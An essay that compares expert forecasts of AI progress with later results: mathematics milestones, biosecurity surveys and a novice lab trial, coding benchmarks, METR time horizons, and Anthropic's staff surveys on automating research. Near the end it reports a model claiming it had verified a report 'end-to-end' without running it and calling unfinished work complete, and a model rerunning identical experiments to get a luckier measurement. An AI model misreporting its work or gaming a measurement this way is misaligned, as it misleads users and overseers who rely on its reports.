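The largest errors in these surveys are forecasts about mathematics. In 2023, respondents expected that AI would take 22 years to routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems worthy of the top journals. They expected it to take 27 years to solve a long-standing unsolved problem when given a list of them and no further human input. AI solved long-standing problems in 2026, more than two decades ahead of the forecast. Whether it has also met the milestone on publishable theorems depends on how strictly one reads the wording.

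In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

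It is hard to dispute that the milestone on unsolved problems has been met, because it requires only one success. A strict grader could more easily argue that the milestone on publishable theorems has not been met. That milestone includes choosing what to prove, whereas the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed, and "routinely" has no numerical threshold.

Other surveys use milestones that are easier to meet. *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The AI Impacts survey also gave these problems as examples of long-standing ones, but its milestone rules out further human input, whereas LEAP's wording counts any proof to which AI contributed substantially, however much mathematicians did.

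The forecasts for publishable theorems had not moved steadily towards the right answer. The median was 50 years in 2016 and 15 years in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, while the dates for many language tasks came closer, Grace and colleagues found almost no change for theorems among people who named years. (The 22 years in the 2023 results is a combined forecast, so it doesn't show that respondents had become more pessimistic than the 2022 median.)

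Respondents predicted contest mathematics much more accurately. In 2022 the median date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, was 2027, down from 2051 in the first survey. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies' systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so 2027 was, if anything, slightly late. The 2022 median for publishable theorems was 2037, ten years after the date for the Putnam. If the first gold-medal score at the Olympiad stands in for the Putnam, the actual gap between contest mathematics and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture was ten months.

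## Biosecurity experts' dates for AI performance that arrived within months

The mathematics forecasts were proved wrong after about three years. In early 2025, a group of biosecurity experts predicted that an AI result was more than five years away, but a model achieved it before the researchers had published the forecast.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how language models might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put that risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities.

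One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. Because of the survey's findings, Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, to have virologists take the test in teams. OpenAI's o3 matched the best of the five teams. A second capability, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats, had probably also arrived, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

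### Whether the capability already existed

The order of events determines whether the experts were wrong about the present or the near future. TIME's *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict* (2025) gives the survey dates, TechTarget gives the date of o3's preview, and OpenAI (2025) gives the model's release date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | The institute surveys the experts and superforecasters |
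| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces a preview of o3 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 |
| April 2025 | SecureBio reveals models' scores on the virology test; the institute dates o3's score to this month |
| July 2025 | The institute publishes the study |

The capability arrived within about two months of the survey's close. The preview is the only evidence that it already existed while the experts were answering, and that evidence is weak because OpenAI had almost four more months to work on the model before releasing it. TIME wrote that AI "had already" met the bar, which was true when the story appeared in July but is unproven for February. The institute accurately wrote that some capabilities came in the months after the survey.

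AI Impacts calls a task "feasible" if a laboratory could achieve it within a year. By that standard, matching the virologists was feasible throughout the survey, since a laboratory did it a few months later.

The respondents did not know that SecureBio was testing models, and nobody had yet measured the teams' performance. They therefore had to guess both how well the best virologists would do and how fast the models would improve. A respondent who was right about AI but overestimated the virologists would still have given a date that was too late.

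### From 0.3% to 1.5%

TIME's headline came from putting the survey and the test together: experts had said that a match would raise the risk fivefold, and a model had now matched the team. For a single expert who held both figures, the step is valid. Let q be her probability that AI will pass the test by early 2026, the date in the question, and r her estimate of the yearly risk if it doesn't. Then

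0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. Her 0.3% forecast therefore implies that she thought a match was unlikely, and now that it has happened, she should raise her forecast to 1.5%.

The forecasts don't seem to have changed. Later in 2025 the institute asked a second group of 77 forecasters and experts, some of whom may also have taken part in the first survey, about a nearly identical risk. By then o3 had been on sale for months, and the median was still 0.3%. The respondents may not have heard about o3's score, or they may have found a real score less alarming than an imagined one. Also, an expert who expects a match after 2030 and is told to suppose one in early 2026 is supposing that AI in general has advanced much faster than she thought, and part of her 1.5% reflects that faster progress.

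The first group's answers contain another oddity. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, a far more direct danger than a high mark on a written test, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With so few experts, chance could explain why this came out below 1.5%. But it does look as if many respondents read the test score as a sign of much broader abilities. (With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the 1.25% fell to 0.4%.)

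### What the virology test measures

A high score shows that a model can answer well-posed questions about laboratory work, and it can be compared with the scores of specialists who answered the same kind of question. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a recent model, therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

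Models now have a large lead over experts on knowledge alone. In the same report's results for a related test on human pathogens, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, and all the models compared scored between 48% and 61%. The experts answered only questions from their own fields, which should have helped them.

None of this shows what happens when a beginner uses the model. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. The gap between test results and practical work also appears outside biology. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities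 index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, measured the help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. One of those models was o3, which had matched the best team of virologists.

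The participants worked alone in the laboratory on harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The result rules out less than it seems to, because so few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

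The AI group made more partial progress, with its members ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the easiest core task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. These results suggest a modest benefit of uncertain size, too small to get many beginners to the end in eight weeks.

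The transcripts suggest why the virology score did not carry over. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got details wrong on a task that required precision, and the participants could not spot the errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people using the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more confident that the models would have helped them. This is a reason for caution when collecting opinions about AI from experts who haven't used it for the task in question.

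Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so it doesn't show what they could have done on their own. The models they used are also well over a year old, and more practised users might have got more out of them.

### How experts predicted the trial

Before the results were in, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many beginners in each group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

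| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

Most respondents expected too much of both the beginners and the models. A few months earlier, the institute's first group had expected too little of AI on the written test. The biosecurity studies therefore don't show that experts consistently underestimate AI. Raising forecasts of practical help to correct for the low forecasts of test scores would have made them less accurate.

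The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are. But Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The ranking also depends on what one compares. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. If the pooled estimate, that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4, is about right, the virologists were closer on the effect of AI and mainly misjudged how capable beginners are.

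Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. For 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish, and for 2030 they predicted 11%. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The respondents had now seen both the original result and one another's forecasts, and they probably gave that result too much weight, since the 5.2% was based on four people and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

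### A coding test and a measure of task length

The institute's monthly panel, which answered the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, has also made forecasts that can be checked against scores. In the survey of 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists predicted what the best result would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming-contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the collection earlier that year, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

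The median expert expected 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

But the set contained only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The organisers also change the problems regularly, and a later set may be harder. The median forecast for 2026 was still too low, since it amounts to two problems out of 15, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

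In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human professionals on software tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 80% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

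The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute observed that most of the increase panellists had forecast for the year had already happened, with more than seven months left.

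People who follow the field closely can make the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% success, would reach 24 hours by December, up from about five. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative because a new model's horizon had been estimated at around 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and the best models succeed at most of them. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describing any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in the title of a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that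 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Forecasters who started from current scores

Another group of forecasters did much better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict several AI scores for the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and another organisation. Unlike the biosecurity experts, these forecasters could see recent scores beside the questions.

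| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
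| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecasts for the first two are nearly exact, and the other three have errors in both directions. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which is further from the forecast.

Respondents did not all see the same scores. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised three of them, but AI Digest did not update its figures until several weeks after the survey had opened. Some respondents' explanations of their software forecasts showed that they had reasoned from the older score of 55%. In mathematics, reaching 40% would be a twentyfold rise for those who saw the old score of 2%, but less than a doubling for those who saw the new score of 24%. The median was very accurate, but it combines answers to both versions of the question, so some of that accuracy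 may be luck.

Providing current scores was also only one of the differences between this survey and the others. These forecasters looked one year ahead, while the biosecurity experts were dating an event that could be decades away. They also followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those early dates don't seem to explain their success, because forecasters who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks slightly better. Having the current score in front of them also didn't prevent people from underestimating Cybench by 20 points.

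An outdated starting figure contributed to a low forecast on another question. The forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They had started from $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for a small part of the error.

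They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and related risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI links this to the 2025 biosecurity study, which it says showed that experts drastically underestimated how much models help people. But that study compared forecasts with a test score, and when Active Site measured help to beginners, the forecasters had overestimated it. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement about its models, so it can't settle whether experts underestimate or overestimate how much models help people.

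### Test first, and date the answer

Williams and colleagues surveyed experts before running the test. If they had tested first, they could have told the experts that a model had matched the virologists and asked about the current risk, instead of asking about a hypothetical future that turned out to be two months away. Nobody can test everything on a planner's list, but where a test exists, running it is much better than asking experts to guess the score. Experts are more useful on questions the test doesn't cover, such as whether a beginner could use the answers.

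A test result needs a date as much as an opinion does. METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes much longer, and it skips some. In May 2026 it listed three recent models that it had not measured. A planner who looked up the best 80% horizon on 7 May would have found half the figure published the next day, although Mythos could do the same things on both days. The label should give the date of the result and name the model behind it, so that a reader can check whether newer models have come out.

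For virology, "AI assistance: existing" would combine two findings that need separate entries. In April 2025, o3 matched the best of five expert teams on a written test. In a later trial, models from June to August 2025 did not measurably help beginners finish a sequence of laboratory tasks, though the trial could easily have missed a doubling of their odds of finishing.

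## Anthropic's staff surveys on whether its models could replace a junior researcher

By early 2026, Claude models were passing most of the tests that Anthropic, their developer, had built to show that they could not do its researchers' work. Because a test can show that a model lacks a capability only if the model fails it, Anthropic instead asked its staff whether the newest model could replace a junior researcher.

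Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy then in force, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to keep strong security around the model and write a detailed case explaining how it had made the risks from a model with harmful goals acceptable.

### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic used its automated research tests to rule capabilities out. A model that failed tasks a junior researcher should manage was not ready for the job. Passing was much weaker evidence that a model was ready, because the job involves more than the tests cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, shows that the tests could no longer rule out much.

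| Task | Mark to beat | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level code | 300 times faster, which would take an expert about 40 hours | 190 times with standard scaffolding, 427 with experimental scaffolding |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster (4 to 8 hours) | 34 times |
| Complete scaled-down versions of real research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex checks (40 hours) | 66% |

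Better scaffolding more than doubled the result on the first task, which suggested to Anthropic that its tools were limiting the model's performance. The company called its case for placing Opus 4.6 below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and based it mainly on the staff survey.

### Sixteen employees and one question

Sixteen members of the technical staff took part. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, but this one also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who seldom use a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

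The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (L4 in Anthropic's grades) within three months, given improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Respondents could say yes because they thought the model could already replace such a researcher, or because they expected that engineers could make the necessary improvements in that time.

Eleven people said replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view on replacement. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had an easier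 or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore reports that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

According to the same card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace a junior researcher if it had "sufficiently powerful" scaffolding. This is compatible with the zero, because such scaffolding might take more than three months to build. But a reader who saw only the zero would not guess that some staff thought the model itself was good enough.

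Staff comments show why someone impressed by the model could still answer "unlikely". Several respondents said it had enough raw power for junior-level work and sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some guidance. They also said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large bodies of code. As in the AI Impacts surveys, people were more willing to say that AI could do individual tasks than a whole job.

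Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold. It said only that it would expect many, from most or all parts of the company. The survey mattered more to Anthropic's argument than to its precautions. The company already had the required security in place, and it prepared the case about harmful goals because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

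In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey. He still thought that the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, and that other companies had worse systems for making such decisions.

### What METR found

Anthropic repeated the survey result in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on unpublished material, including the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

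METR found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought it fell short, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

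In a post of 8 May about the review, METR (2026) describes the error as counting a missing response as a negative one. This does not quite fit the system card, where the 11, three and two first answers add up to 16, so none is missing. Either the person concerned first answered yes and never withdrew it, or Anthropic had sorted an unclear answer into one of the categories.

A larger problem was the wording of the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance of replacement at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 respondents had said 45%, the headline result would have been that nobody believed the model met the threshold. "Under 50%" is too wide a range for a decision in which even a small chance matters. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

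METR also thought the survey's presentation might have encouraged low answers, though it rated this problem as minor. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and staff read at the start that their answers would help decide the matter. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Nobody has given a similar group a neutral version, so the size of any effect is unknown.

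It gave the sample size the same rating. If one in ten employees thought the model could do the job, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). So even if none of the 16 had really thought the model could do the job, that would have been weak evidence that nobody in the company did.

The Risk Report also left out the word "modest" from the survey's question about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. An employee could think that modest improvements would not be enough but that a large engineering effort would be, so the omission made the staff sound slightly more sceptical than they were.

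METR's remaining objections were about what Anthropic could conclude from the answers. Even if AI can't replace a junior researcher, it might speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it.

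Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe that way was very low. METR based this largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the Risk Report. Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from public use in February, when it had to decide whether to release the model.

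The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, an arrangement METR hopes to end. But Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published and removed nothing.

### Asking only the people who said yes

Following up with respondents is reasonable because a short conversation can reveal misunderstandings. In the OECD's study of adult tests, experts with nearly the same expectations gave very different ratings because they had understood the instructions differently. Anthropic also had a specific reason to suspect a misunderstanding, since it would be odd to believe that a model can replace a colleague but can't manage a week-long task with help.

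Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, not the other eleven. But someone who answered "unlikely" might also have misread the question, for example by picturing a senior researcher.

Suppose that four of 16 employees think the model could do the job and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six employees answer yes, but three of them mean no. If the company speaks only to those six and clears up every misunderstanding, the count of yes answers falls to three. If it does the same with all 16, it gets the true figure of four.

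More generally, if y is the true share of yes opinions and e is the share of each group that misreads the question, the first count gives

y(1 − e) + (1 − y)e,

and perfect follow-up of the yes answers alone gives

y(1 − e).

The second figure can never be higher than y, so this kind of follow-up can only understate the number of people who think the model is ready. Under these assumptions, it still brings the result closer to the truth whenever y is below one-third. In the example, the count was two too high before the follow-up and one too low after it. But in a safety assessment, missing a real yes is usually worse than counting a false one.

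The calculation depends on people saying what they think. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it could judge only from Anthropic's summaries. It rated the selective follow-up as another minor issue.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR had more serious doubts about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because of a trial it ran in 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

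The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on average when they could use AI.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, because the programmers used models from early 2025 on projects where their own experience gave them a big advantage. It is more relevant that they had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

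Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey made a similar judgement. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, a doubling. Some of that spread may be real, because their jobs differ. But Anthropic also treated a low estimate as a reason to doubt a respondent who said the model could replace a junior researcher, and the trial suggests that such estimates are a poor way to check that answer.

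The programmers in the trial overestimated AI, so the trial doesn't show that staff underestimate it. If Anthropic's employees are similarly optimistic, some of the five yes answers may have been too generous. But judging whether a model saves you time is different from judging whether it could do a colleague's job after three months of engineering. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge how much a model they had used only briefly might improve with better tools, and it asked Anthropic to report how long respondents had worked with each model.

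### Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran another survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it announced in April 2026. One of 18 participants thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had not discussed the question with the respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

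Publishing the unadjusted answers avoids the bias of a one-sided follow-up but leaves any misreadings uncorrected. Anthropic expected the numbers to fall, but that expectation is weak evidence because it comes from a follow-up that could hardly have raised them.

If the one and the four were different people, five of 18 (28%) leaned towards yes, compared with five of 16 (31%) in the first answers about Opus 4.6. The share was almost the same, even though Mythos Preview did better on all four tasks in the table above when both models used standard scaffolding. Staff had noticed an improvement, since they estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have become more demanding as the models improved, or the two small groups may have differed by chance.

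Anthropic described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace a junior researcher. Zvi objected that the company should have asked whether they were *inconsistent* with the model being able to, and he thought they were not. His objection is valid but incomplete. A result can be consistent with both possibilities, and it counts against replacement only if it would be less likely with a model that could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic had said in February that it would expect a model above the threshold to receive many yes answers across the company, and five of 18 falls short of that. This shortfall is weaker evidence if staff would be slow to recognise such a model, and they had not had Mythos Preview for long.

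By then, the survey question also no longer matched the policy. The test in a revised version was whether AI could replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Even if everyone surveyed had agreed that Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, that would not have meant that the model met the first condition.

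Anthropic said it placed Mythos Preview below the new threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic considered the judgement well informed, but admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders. The judgement still relied on staff opinion, and outsiders could check less of it than of the survey, which at least had questions and counts that METR could criticise.

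Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising some code, most of them reruns of identical code to get a better measurement by chance. The model did better in a test by an outside partner, where it rediscovered four of the five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning project, work that might have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. But unlike much research, the project had a clear goal and gave quick feedback.

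Staff had also claimed early on that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims could bias the result. Its follow-up on Opus 4.6 had the same weakness.

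### Daily use replaces the survey

The system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, published between June and September, do not report a survey on whether the models could replace researchers. In these cards, Anthropic again gives the most weight to its own experience of using the models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Staff answers on replacing a junior researcher | Other evidence Anthropic cited |
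|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 5 of 16 did not say "unlikely" at first; after follow-up, 15 did and 1 gave no direct answer | Failures on real tasks that a junior researcher would find easy |
| Mythos Preview | April | 1 of 18 said it already could; 4 gave even odds within three months | Daily use, examples of failures, the trend in test scores |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | None reported | Daily use, a sample of 886 uses, the trend in test scores, testing by METR |
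| Opus 5 | July | None reported | Daily use, the trend in test scores, internal measures of research speed |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September | None reported | Daily use, a test built from real engineering problems, the trend in test scores, testing by METR |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. For it, the company used Claude to search 886 everyday uses for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In the largest group of published examples, 41 cases or about 5%, the model stated guesses as fact. In another 16, it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. When one user asked it to rebuild a revenue report, it said it had verified the result "end-to-end" without running it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it.

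Readers learn much more about what the model gets wrong from these examples than from the word "unlikely". But new researchers also state guesses as fact, and Anthropic did not run the same search on their work. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the 5% figure whether the model is worse than the junior employee it would replace.

The company also watched for faster progress by combining many test scores into an index and checking whether new models rose above the existing trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 adds that the company would have expected its staff to adopt the model more quickly if it had been a big practical advance for research. This evidence doesn't depend on what employees say about the model, though adoption can also lag for reasons unrelated to capability.

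By September, Anthropic had stopped running most of the old automated tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes a replacement called CoBench. In CoBench, a model gets a copy of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

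The 85% mark is Anthropic's own estimate, but unlike the survey, it is a stated level that a model must reach. Anthropic's opinion of a model still affects how it interprets the score. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the test, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test may have understated the ability of Mythos 5.1, which tended to carry out shorter investigations.

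METR had recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, finer answer options and details of respondents' access to the model. The Mythos Preview survey had only two more participants, and the three later cards report no survey that could show whether Anthropic took the rest of the advice. METR had also asked for other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending. CoBench and the index broadly meet that request, but Anthropic keeps many of its measures of research speed secret for competitive reasons.

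For the September card, METR used scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and a few tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the tasks that required the most judgement, which matched the employee's impression. METR suspected that the model was not able enough to automate AI research fully or speed it up drastically, but said this was uncertain. Anthropic was also less confident than before that the risk was low, because its older tests no longer helped and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

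### A quarter of the research, and an "intern"

Later that month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The February figure somewhat supports Anthropic's reading of its first survey. If Opus 4.6 had been able to replace junior researchers that month, we might expect it to have led more of the work, although companies can be slow to use a model's full abilities. The August figure is consistent with the September system card, because a model can lead a quarter of the work under supervision and still be far from replacing the whole research staff.

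But entry-level researchers also work under supervision. The rise from under 1% to 26% makes it much more plausible that a current model could do that job. However, the system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't report what staff thought about that question, and the April answers are about a model that newer ones have surpassed.

Anthropic based the 26% figure on ratings by its own models. This avoids relying on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, which METR's trial gives good reason to distrust. But the raters may share some of the faults of the models they are rating, including describing unfinished work as complete.

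OpenAI used a label that sounds similar to the one in Anthropic's surveys. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". A planner comparing the two companies' statements might conclude that OpenAI had an automated junior researcher, while Anthropic's models were "not close" to replacing its own researchers.

The companies may agree about what AI can do. An intern usually works on tasks that someone else has chosen and will check. Anthropic's surveys asked about an employee who can manage a week of loosely defined work, and its current threshold concerns the entire research staff, including senior people. OpenAI's plans also distinguish an intern from a researcher, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it announced the intern.

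## How to run a panel on what AI can do now

As with the virology questions, an organiser should first run any test that is affordable. A council that wonders whether software can transcribe its meetings, for example, can give the software a recording and read the result. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, see no need for expert judgement where someone can simply observe the answer. Most expert panels deal with questions that nobody can settle so directly, such as Colson and Cooke's example of how toxic a new substance is to humans, which researchers could measure in theory but not in practice.

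A panel is still useful for questions that tests can't settle. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, and nobody can test a system that a team could build but hasn't. Some tests would be dangerous or very expensive. A system that scores well may still fail at ordinary work, and a low score may reflect poor prompts or missing tools, as the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out.

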